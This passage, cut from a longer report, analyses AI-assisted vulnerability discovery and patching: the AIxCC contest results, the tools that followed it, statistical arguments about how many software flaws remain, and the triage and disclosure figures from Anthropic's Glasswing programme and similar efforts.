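The fuzzers had an advantage because the researchers ran only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while a competing system had to divide its time among all of a project's harnesses, sometimes dozens. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test whether systems could repair them and tell similar ones apart. So the 54% that fuzzing found is not an estimate of what it would find in real software. OSS-Fuzz has tested many of these projects for years, and the real flaws still in them are mostly ones that fuzzing has missed.

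Java programs were harder to fuzz, partly because they often take highly structured input, such as XML, and partly because the fuzzers' starting files were poor. Many of the Java flaws also caused endless loops or exhausted memory, which slows fuzzing down.

Language models probably account for most of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found. FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to parallel fuzzing, found several of these flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the change and work out what input would reach it. Others lay behind compression, text patterns or URL encoding. These stop a fuzzer much as a checksum does, but a model can reproduce them after reading the code.

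Both of the C flaws that no one managed to trigger were in curl. Triggering them required an input that would produce the correct value after encryption or a series of bit operations, and the models kept getting the calculations wrong. Zhang and colleagues think the models need a tool that checks the result.

One harness for the Java PDF library PDFBox could reach six flaws, four that made the program run too long and two that used up its memory. Timeouts look alike, so the systems had trouble telling one flaw from another. The easiest flaw to find also stopped the program before it could reach some of the others. A system could have fixed that flaw in its own copy of the program and kept searching, but none tried to.

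Mundane problems caused individual systems to miss some flaws that fuzzing could find. Wireshark's 47 harnesses were about 455 megabytes each and filled some systems' disks. One flaw in systemd, a set of core Linux programs, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the same input, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid proof.

### From the contest to working tools

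Four teams released their code on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. All seven had been written for a cloud setup that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Some teams, however, had released versions or instructions for a single machine. Trail of Bits, for example, said that Buttercup could run on a laptop.

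Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform called OSS-CRS and moved Atlantis's bug-finding parts onto it. Moving the largest part took one person a little over four days of work. Atlantis found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects, running on one 32-core machine with 24 hours and $50 of model credits per project. Maintainers had fixed three of the ten by the time the paper appeared.

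The platform now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had used the platform to find 25 flaws in 16 projects by April 2026. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* claims 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. When the paid effort ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. The teams had to change their systems for this work. In the contest a program scored the results, but maintainers needed reports they could understand, and real projects did not all come in the same format.

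Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them by May 2026, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed red tape, unfamiliarity and confidence in existing security staff. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department. It had to build a new system for this because the software on these devices usually comes as machine code without source code.

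### What the 2025 results are worth now

Because the contest used planted flaws, the total was known, unlike in a search of real software. Seven well-funded systems together missed nine of the 63. But each planted flaw had to be provable through a harness the organisers supplied, and almost half came with a recent change that pointed towards the flaw. The contest therefore didn't measure how well a system could start on a project with no harnesses or find a mistake that triggers no alarm. The later discoveries are better evidence of practical value, but nobody knows how many flaws the systems overlooked in Android or Linux.

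Models have also improved a great deal since the competition, when the finalists relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On the day of the awards, Andrew Carney, who ran the programme for DARPA, called the results "the new floor", according to Axios.

The contest systems' repairs can be compared fairly directly with those of later coding agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of coding agent and model, all available in February 2026, on the same 63 flaws. Each agent received the code, an input that caused the crash and the crash report, and had three attempts. The best repaired about 45 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36, while an agent using a model from early 2025 had repaired 33. All seven contest systems together repaired 43, but they had to find the flaws first. The finalists took two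 years to build their systems, while the 2026 agents were standard products with default settings.

The evidence on discovery is less direct. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier on Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Agents using general-purpose models have since found hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel. Current models would very likely beat the 2025 systems at finding the planted flaws, at least those that depend on understanding code.

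The finalists respond that their tools cost less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 having Claude search a large codebase and find only minor bugs. Brunson's firm makes one of the alternatives, so his estimate is not neutral. The two options also overlap, because the contest systems call commercial models themselves. On OSS-CRS, an operator can switch to a newer model by editing a configuration file and keep the software that checks proofs, tests repairs and stops spending at a set limit.

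Newer models still struggle with harder repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex, high-impact flaws from real software. The models rarely repaired a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved.

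## How many undiscovered flaws remain

Repairing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. The chance of that depends on how many other flaws the software contains. Suppose an attacker has found one flaw in the scan library, and the maintainer, who doesn't know which one, repairs eight flaws. If the library had ten flaws to begin with, there is an 80% chance that the attacker's flaw was among the eight. If it had 10,000, the chance is less than 0.1%, and the attacker can find another flaw about as easily as before.

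Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether real software is closer to having few flaws or a practically endless supply. If flaws are few, it makes sense to try to find them all. If they are practically endless, defenders should spend more on fast updates and on limiting the damage from a break-in.

### The case for an endless supply

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argued that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. A method that listed every insecure state of every program would also solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist. Checking the states one at a time is also infeasible, because the number of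 possible states of a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. Spring adds that people should expect undiscovered flaws wherever a length field affects how a program reads a file. The scan library's caption format has such a field.

A program can have a vast number of insecure states but only a few flaws. The missing comparison in the caption code creates an insecure state for every overlong caption that anyone could write, yet adding one line removes them all. The proof does mean that no general method can confirm, for every program, that the last flaw is gone, but it doesn't establish how many flaws a particular program has.

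Others have thought the number of undiscovered flaws manageable. Spring quotes the security analyst Dan Geer, who believed flaws were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them.

### What old vulnerability records show

If fixing flaws uses up the supply, people should find fewer of them in a given version of a program as it ages. In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for such a decline using 1,391 flaws from a US government database. It found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, so even on this favourable estimate half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after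 that time.

The database often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give priority to security. Of the flaws already in the code in May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half, a statistically significant fall. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found. The study had counted 87 of them, so about 42 would have remained.

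The supply of undiscovered flaws shrank, but slowly. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface, even though the system's developers were looking for them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no consistent trend across a larger group of projects, although some had strong upward or downward trends.

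Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because few flaws are left or because researchers have lost interest. The 2026 figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. AI has greatly increased the amount of searching, so the number of reported flaws can rise steeply while the number of undiscovered ones falls.

### How often two people find the same flaw

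Rediscovery, in which a second person independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about, avoids part of this problem. It also bears directly on whether a repair does any good. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a repair has a cost, because it tells attackers about the flaw before everyone has installed the update. In Rescorla's model, publication reduces the total damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

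Here p is the chance that attackers would have found the same flaw themselves. Private damage comes from attacks while the flaw is secret, and public damage comes from attacks after it becomes known.

Suppose the public damage is $10 million and the private damage is $5 million. Publishing helps only if p is above 10/15, or 67%. If faster updates cut the public damage to $1 million, the threshold falls to 1/6, or 17%. Finding flaws is therefore worth more when users install repairs quickly.

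The best pre-AI data on how often different people find the same flaw come from Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They obtained details of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. CyberScoop reported that after a year, others had discovered about 5.7% of a typical stockpile of such flaws. The figure was 0.87% after 90 days, a common deadline for fixing a reported flaw, and 40% after 14 years, so most of these flaws stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

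The 90-day and one-year rates are well below both thresholds in the example, but the 14-year rate is above the lower one. Low short-term rates suited governments that keep flaws secret for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose them.

But the real rates were probably higher. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) cautioned that it compared a private collection with public records, when ideally it would have compared several private collections. If two spy agencies both knew about a flaw and neither disclosed it, the study counted it as unknown to others. The study also warned against applying its results to different kinds of data. People had turned the flaws in this collection into working exploits, so these flaws may not resemble those in ordinary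 bug reports.

AI probably makes rediscovery much more common, because thousands of people can now give the same model the same code. There is little direct evidence. According to an OpenAI passage quoted on Hacker News, the company's Codex Security tool independently identified the code behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. That is 67%, compared with RAND's 5.7% a year, but it covers only six flaws in one program, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. If the true figure for AI-found flaws is close to that, Rescorla's argument against publishing repairs no longer holds, even if updates are fairly slow.

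### The cost of finding one more flaw

The total number of flaws matters less if the remaining ones are too expensive to find. Spring left open whether defenders could make finding another flaw cost more than the flaw is worth to an attacker, a question that has been partly answered for fuzzing.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again. But finding one new flaw in the same time might take twice as many machines, and the next one would double the number again.

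The reason is that some flaws are much rarer than others. If a random input has a chance pᵢ of triggering flaw i, then the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the scan library's easiest flaw, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. A million inputs will find about 11 flaws, including most of those that more than one input in a million triggers, but will miss most of the rarer ones. Each doubling of the inputs finds roughly one more flaw, so finding ten more takes about a billion inputs.

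Fixing the flaws a fuzzer finds can make it much harder for attackers with the same fuzzer to find more. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Repairs can therefore protect software that still has very many flaws, as long as the remaining ones are hard enough to find.

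Böhme and Falk's result has limits. They simulated millions of machines by rescaling the timing of recorded runs as if the fuzzer had been faster. They also assumed that machines could share discoveries instantly, so their estimate of how many machines are needed is too low. And the number of machines needed grows exponentially only when the rarity of flaws roughly follows the pattern in the example. If every flaw were equally hard to trigger, extra machines would find the rest much sooner.

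Most importantly, the result assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Security researchers responding to the work pointed out that a better fuzzer can reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. A model that reads code can reduce it even further. A random change to a scan with a four-byte checksum passes the check about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but an agent can calculate the right value every time. The agent may therefore find in an afternoon a flaw that fuzzing could not reach with any realistic number of machines.

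The exponential cost may well return when people run the same model repeatedly. Each run is partly random, which is why Google's Chrome team scans the same code more than once. The formula still works if n is the number of runs and pᵢ is the chance that one run finds flaw i. After a few runs, the model will have found the flaws it notices easily, and the rest will take longer. We can't tell from Böhme and Falk's data whether the cost of finding each additional flaw would double, because their experiments involved only fuzzers. Switching to a new model changes all the probabilities at once.

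*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) explored the same difference with a simple mathematical model, using one number for the initial speed of a search and another for how quickly flaws become harder to find. In this model, creativity matters more than speed in the long run. Basic fuzzers ran out of flaws to find within months, while slower but more creative searches were still finding them after ten years.

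The effort needed to find flaws also depends on how much attention the software has already received. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) describes a three-day test that found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs from Ubuntu Linux and was still finding more when it ended. The researchers didn't run the same test on projects in OSS-Fuzz because they thought a few days on their own server would almost certainly find nothing new. Not all of the Ubuntu bugs were vulnerabilities, but the contrast suggests that neglected software still has plenty of flaws that are easy to find.

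### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a program.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another, working independently, finds 150. Sixty flaws are on both lists. The second team found 60 of the first team's 200 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the program, its 150 finds imply a total of

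200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

Together the teams have found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different flaws, so about 210 of the estimated 500 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 80 in either direction.

The estimate depends on the two searches being independent, and they usually aren't. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Suppose a program has 500 flaws, and one team finds 200 and the other 150, with 120 on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250. The teams have found 230 different flaws, so they would conclude that only 20 were left when the real number was 270.

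Using a fuzzer for one search and an agent for the other would help, as would using models from different companies. But comparing two lists can't reveal flaws that neither method can find, so the result estimates only how many flaws the two methods can reach, and the total may be much larger. The estimate can also be far too high if one team searches only the file-reading code and the other only the networking code, because their lists will barely overlap.

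Spring rejects this method for fuzzing because the two searches aren't independent and because it is hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw. An agent that explains the cause of each crash makes it easier to match crashes to flaws, but it doesn't make the searches independent. Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) also borrowed from ecology, treating flaws as species that a survey has yet to record. It stressed that flaws may exist even when a fuzzer finds none.

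### Firefox after three models

Firefox is the best public test of whether flaws run out, because several strong models have searched it in turn. The first two counts in the table come from *The zero-days are numbered*, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, published in April 2026. The third is OpenAI's, as reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

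| Model | Flaws found | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Fixed in Firefox 148 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | Fixed in Firefox 150, April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | Reported in November 2026 |

The jump from 22 to 271 shows that one model's results are a poor guide to how many flaws remain. When Opus 4.6 stopped finding new flaws, Firefox could have seemed nearly free of them. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

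Mozilla nevertheless wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. One main reason was that Mythos could find every kind of flaw that human experts could, and an elite human researcher could have found any flaw that it did. The other was that Mozilla's engineers build Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand it, which should limit how strange its flaws can be. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that the defenders' tools had missed. That advantage shrinks if machines can find everything that people can.

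The drop from 271 to 81 flaws seems to support Mozilla, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. Mozilla rated the 81 GPT-6 Cyber flaws as high severity, but only 180 of the 271 Mythos flaws, so the high-severity count fell from 180 to 81. The two searches may also have used different amounts of computing power and covered different parts of the browser.

It is also unclear how many of the 81 serious flaws Mythos missed when it searched the code and how many Mozilla added over the next six months or so. Engineers could find out by tracing each flaw through Firefox's change history, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

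The sequence also can't show how much the two models' findings overlap. Mozilla had already repaired the flaws that Mythos found, so GPT-6 Cyber could not find them again. A fair test would run both models on the same old version of Firefox and compare the flaws they found.

Mozilla is almost certainly right that any fixed version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but defenders may not be able to find them all with today's models. One model may run out of flaws it can find while a stronger model finds many more. *FunFuzz* (2026) shows this on a small scale. In 24-hour tests on GCC, a widely used compiler, an AI-driven fuzzer called Fuzz4All stopped finding many new failures fairly early, while the newer FunFuzz kept finding them to the end. GCC still had plenty of failures to find, so Fuzz4All slowed down because of its own limits.

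Defenders can benefit without finding every flaw. If they use the strongest model first and repair what it finds, attackers with a weaker model will have far fewer flaws to exploit. That protection lasts until the attackers get a better model or the software changes. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared Mozilla's optimism, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

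### Has the flood of Linux flaws peaked?

In November 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, suggested that developers "may" be starting to fix bugs faster than new reports arrive. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that his hope came from BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, whose maintainer had said this was already happening there. Torvalds thought that most other parts had not reached that point.

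The remark is about unfixed reports, not undiscovered flaws. If 50 reports arrive each week and developers fix 60, the queue gets shorter even if people are finding flaws as fast as ever. AI was helping with many of the fixes, so faster repair alone could explain the change. If discovery had peaked, the same amount of searching would produce fewer valid reports. A drop in reports alone wouldn't prove a peak, because Linux reviewers already have more reports than they can handle and some researchers may hold back their findings.

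Torvalds called that month's first test release of Linux 7.4 the largest ever, but its size doesn't settle the question either. Much of the increase came from Coccinelle, a tool that makes the same routine edit in many places at once, so the record number of changed lines doesn't show that the flood of flaws was still growing.

### New code brings new flaws

Repairs can exhaust the supply of flaws only if programmers add new ones more slowly than defenders remove old ones. OpenBSD gives a rough idea of both rates. If Ozment and Schechter's model is right, OpenBSD's 1998 code started with about 12.7 undiscovered flaws per million lines, and 7.5 years of finding and repairing flaws reduced that to about 4.1.

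The newer code was no better than the old code. In the first four years of the study, people found 5.8 flaws per million lines of the 1998 code. The equivalent figure for code added or changed in the next seven versions was 6.2. The true figure for the new code is probably higher, because the study counted some renamed files as new. The rate varied widely between versions, reaching 21.4 in one that introduced important encryption software. Ozment and Schechter suggest that such code attracts more attention from people looking for flaws.

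Shi and colleagues found much the same over a longer period. OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. The improvement came with a large body of old code that people had spent years checking. A project that replaces its code quickly loses some of that benefit and can add new flaws as fast as AI tools remove old ones.

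AI-written code could add new flaws faster. Mozilla warned in a footnote to its April post that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too complicated for people to understand. Flaws could then become more complex at least as quickly as AI gets better at finding them. Mozilla offered no measurements, but its optimism about Firefox assumes that people can still understand the code. If a team uses AI both to write software and to check it, the checker may also overlook the writer's mistakes, just as two searches with one model may miss the same flaws.

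## Checking and reporting what the tools find

When an AI tool finds a flaw in someone else's code, a person usually has to check the finding and then tell somebody who can change the code. This work has fallen far behind discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

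### From a finding to a private report

Suppose the weekend search that found 40 real flaws in the scan library had first reported 60 possible flaws, each with a file meant to trigger it. The researcher starts by running every file on the newest version of the library. A script can do this overnight, and it shows that eight files cause no failure. But a person has to confirm any logic errors, such as scans that open without their password, because those cause no crash.

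Next the researcher removes duplicates. Twelve of the remaining 52 findings have the same cause as another finding, which leaves 40. Software can do much of this work by grouping similar crashes and searching the project's public history for an existing fix, but it can't search the maintainer's private inbox. If another researcher reported the caption flaw last week, coordinated disclosure keeps that report secret, so the maintainer still receives a second one. Duplicate reports become more common as more people run the same model on the same code.

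Severity is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the library. The caption flaw is serious in a mail program that previews attachments, since any stranger can send one, but much less serious in a scanner that opens only files it created. A model given only the library has to estimate severity without knowing how the library is used, and its estimates tend to be too high. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

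The researcher then needs a private way to reach the maintainer. Some projects publish a security address, and others have nobody who answers. GitHub lets projects open a private reporting channel. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that more projects now do so and that researchers are using the channel at record scale.

A good report contains the triggering file, the affected version and an explanation of the cause. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company also labels AI findings as such, includes a suggested patch where it has one, and tries to agree with a project on a sustainable pace before sending it a large batch.

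After that, the maintainer takes over. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) gives people who maintain software written in PHP, a web programming language, the final say on whether a reported flaw is real, whether it concerns their project and how soon to deal with it, and says they don't have to work weekends.

### Shorter deadlines

A researcher can put pressure on a maintainer who does nothing only by publishing the flaw after a deadline. For years the usual deadline was 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut it to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

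According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), Anthropic argues that the 90-day disclosure deadline made sense when a flaw could stay secret for a long time and two researchers seldom found the same one. RAND's pre-AI data on rediscovery are consistent with this. AI makes rediscovery more likely, and may also help developers write fixes sooner.

The new deadlines could still cause trouble for a small project. Our maintainer repairs two flaws a week, so a 30-day deadline leaves time to fix eight or nine of the 40. If all 40 are serious and arrive on the same day, the other 31 or so become public without a fix. Researchers can avoid this by agreeing on a pace with the maintainer, but only if everyone who writes to the project does so. Anthropic's policy allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and longer negotiated schedules for some critical infrastructure. If a maintainer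 hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator. It previously waited 30 days.

### Anthropic's scan in May 2026

The best public record of large-scale triage is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. It describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time. Six outside security firms checked most of the findings that people reviewed, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. Once they or Anthropic had confirmed a flaw, someone looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers.

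Press accounts of the scan differ because Anthropic published two sets of figures, one for all findings and one for the serious ones.

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | about 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Fixed | 97 | 75 |

The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's update. In the middle column, the reported and fixed totals come from the dashboard, as quoted the next day in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The 1,726 comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The number checked is an estimate, calculated by dividing 1,726 by the 90.8% accuracy shown on the dashboard at the time.

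The well-known figure of 90.6% is 1,587 of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. It is not direct evidence about the 16,817 findings that Mythos had rated lower. The reviewers also disagreed with many of the ratings, confirming 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Reports can skip the check, so the stages don't form a simple funnel. At some maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent them 1,129 findings without review, which leaves only about 467 reports that people had checked first. Another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws were still waiting to be reported, so Anthropic's own reviewers and reporters were a bottleneck before maintainers had heard of these flaws.

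### Why 97 out of 23,019 is not a repair rate

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculated that the 97 repaired flaws were about 6% of the 1,596 findings that had reached maintainers. They were only 0.4% of all 23,019 findings, but that total includes false alarms and flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers.

Even a 6% repair rate was too pessimistic in May, because many reports were new. Suppose a company sends out 100 reports a week for ten weeks, and every maintainer takes exactly eight weeks to fix a flaw. At the end of the tenth week, only the first two batches are fixed, so the apparent repair rate is 20%, although every flaw will eventually be fixed. Anthropic made the same point about its own figures, and added that it misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory.

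A fair measure would follow one group of reports for a fixed time. Anthropic doesn't publish that, but the newest dashboard allows a rough upper limit on the share fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, or 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave those totals on 30 November. All 1,596 reports from the May count were more than five months old by 2 November. If all 629 fixes were for those reports, 39% of them would be fixed, but some of the fixes must be for later reports. Unannounced fixes and duplicates among the 1,596 could raise the true share. Even so, the newness of the reports no longer explains most of the shortfall.

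This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include flaws that have been patched, so early on it mostly reflects the quickest maintainers.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen traced the difference from the 629 to two fields in Anthropic's data. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

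VulnCheck's criticism of the accuracy rate, which had risen to 94.2% by November, is stronger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A finding can therefore count as a success even if it gives the maintainer nothing to fix.

### How much outsiders can verify

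In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier also wrote that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued that full details would put users at risk until patches were widely installed, and had promised to publish more after that.

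The ledger is a partial answer. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had written the same text by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, so outsiders had no record to check for about 30,600 of the findings.

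Some of the findings now public are dangerous. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. VulnCheck lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck treats the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers noticed them.

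*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered VulnCheck's criticism. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

### The load on maintainers

Some maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly, because they needed time to design patches. Many were already tired of AI-written reports. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports* quotes a statement by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, that refers to "overworked maintainers". The false reports of 2025 had made people distrust anything from a chatbot. The better reports that followed took longer to deal with, since a maintainer can't simply close them.

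In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects if they agree to sort the results themselves. Poireault reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Three weeks later the dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic explained that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and that it had stopped counting them. According to VulnCheck, the ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Volunteers had probably received well over a thousand reports of flaws that Anthropic had already found.

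Curl's experience shows how far a maintainer's verdict can differ from a security firm's. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public in early November, VulnCheck reports that curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. It had therefore rejected about three-quarters of those it had judged. The 94.2% rate covers only findings that firms had reviewed, so curl's results don't refute it. They do suggest that the rate is a poor guide to unreviewed findings, at least for a project that experts have already searched thoroughly.

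The volume of fixes has become a problem for the Linux kernel. Releases in the Linux 6 series mostly fixed about 500 CVEs each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, and was on course to reach 2,000 with 7.3. Since a new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, that would be about 30 a day. Kernel developers give CVEs to ordinary bug fixes, so most of these aren't emergencies, but someone still has to review each change. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." Kicinski estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

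Patching goes faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software, which means they don't have to contact volunteers or coordinate disclosure.

Even a company that owns the code and has the money to fix it can fall behind. ProPublica reported, in an article republished by Techdirt, that Mythos was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. In April, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a product companies use to share documents. A manager told engineers they were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

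### Sending fewer and better reports

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot called Codename MDASH that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed the duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix to send with the report.

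By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The comparison somewhat favours the pilot, because all six projects came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security and so had more support than most. But Cornelißen, whose small scanning service also checks every finding and attaches proof, claims that 80% of its 120 reports have led to fixes. Both results suggest that maintainers act on a report much more often when the sender has checked it first.

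Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached a released version. The other 41 weren't yet protecting ordinary users, and any that were already in a project's public code could show an attacker where the vulnerability was.

This approach would also be slow to extend. The researchers spent about two days checking each project, so the same team would need more than five working years to cover the 680 projects that Anthropic has written to.

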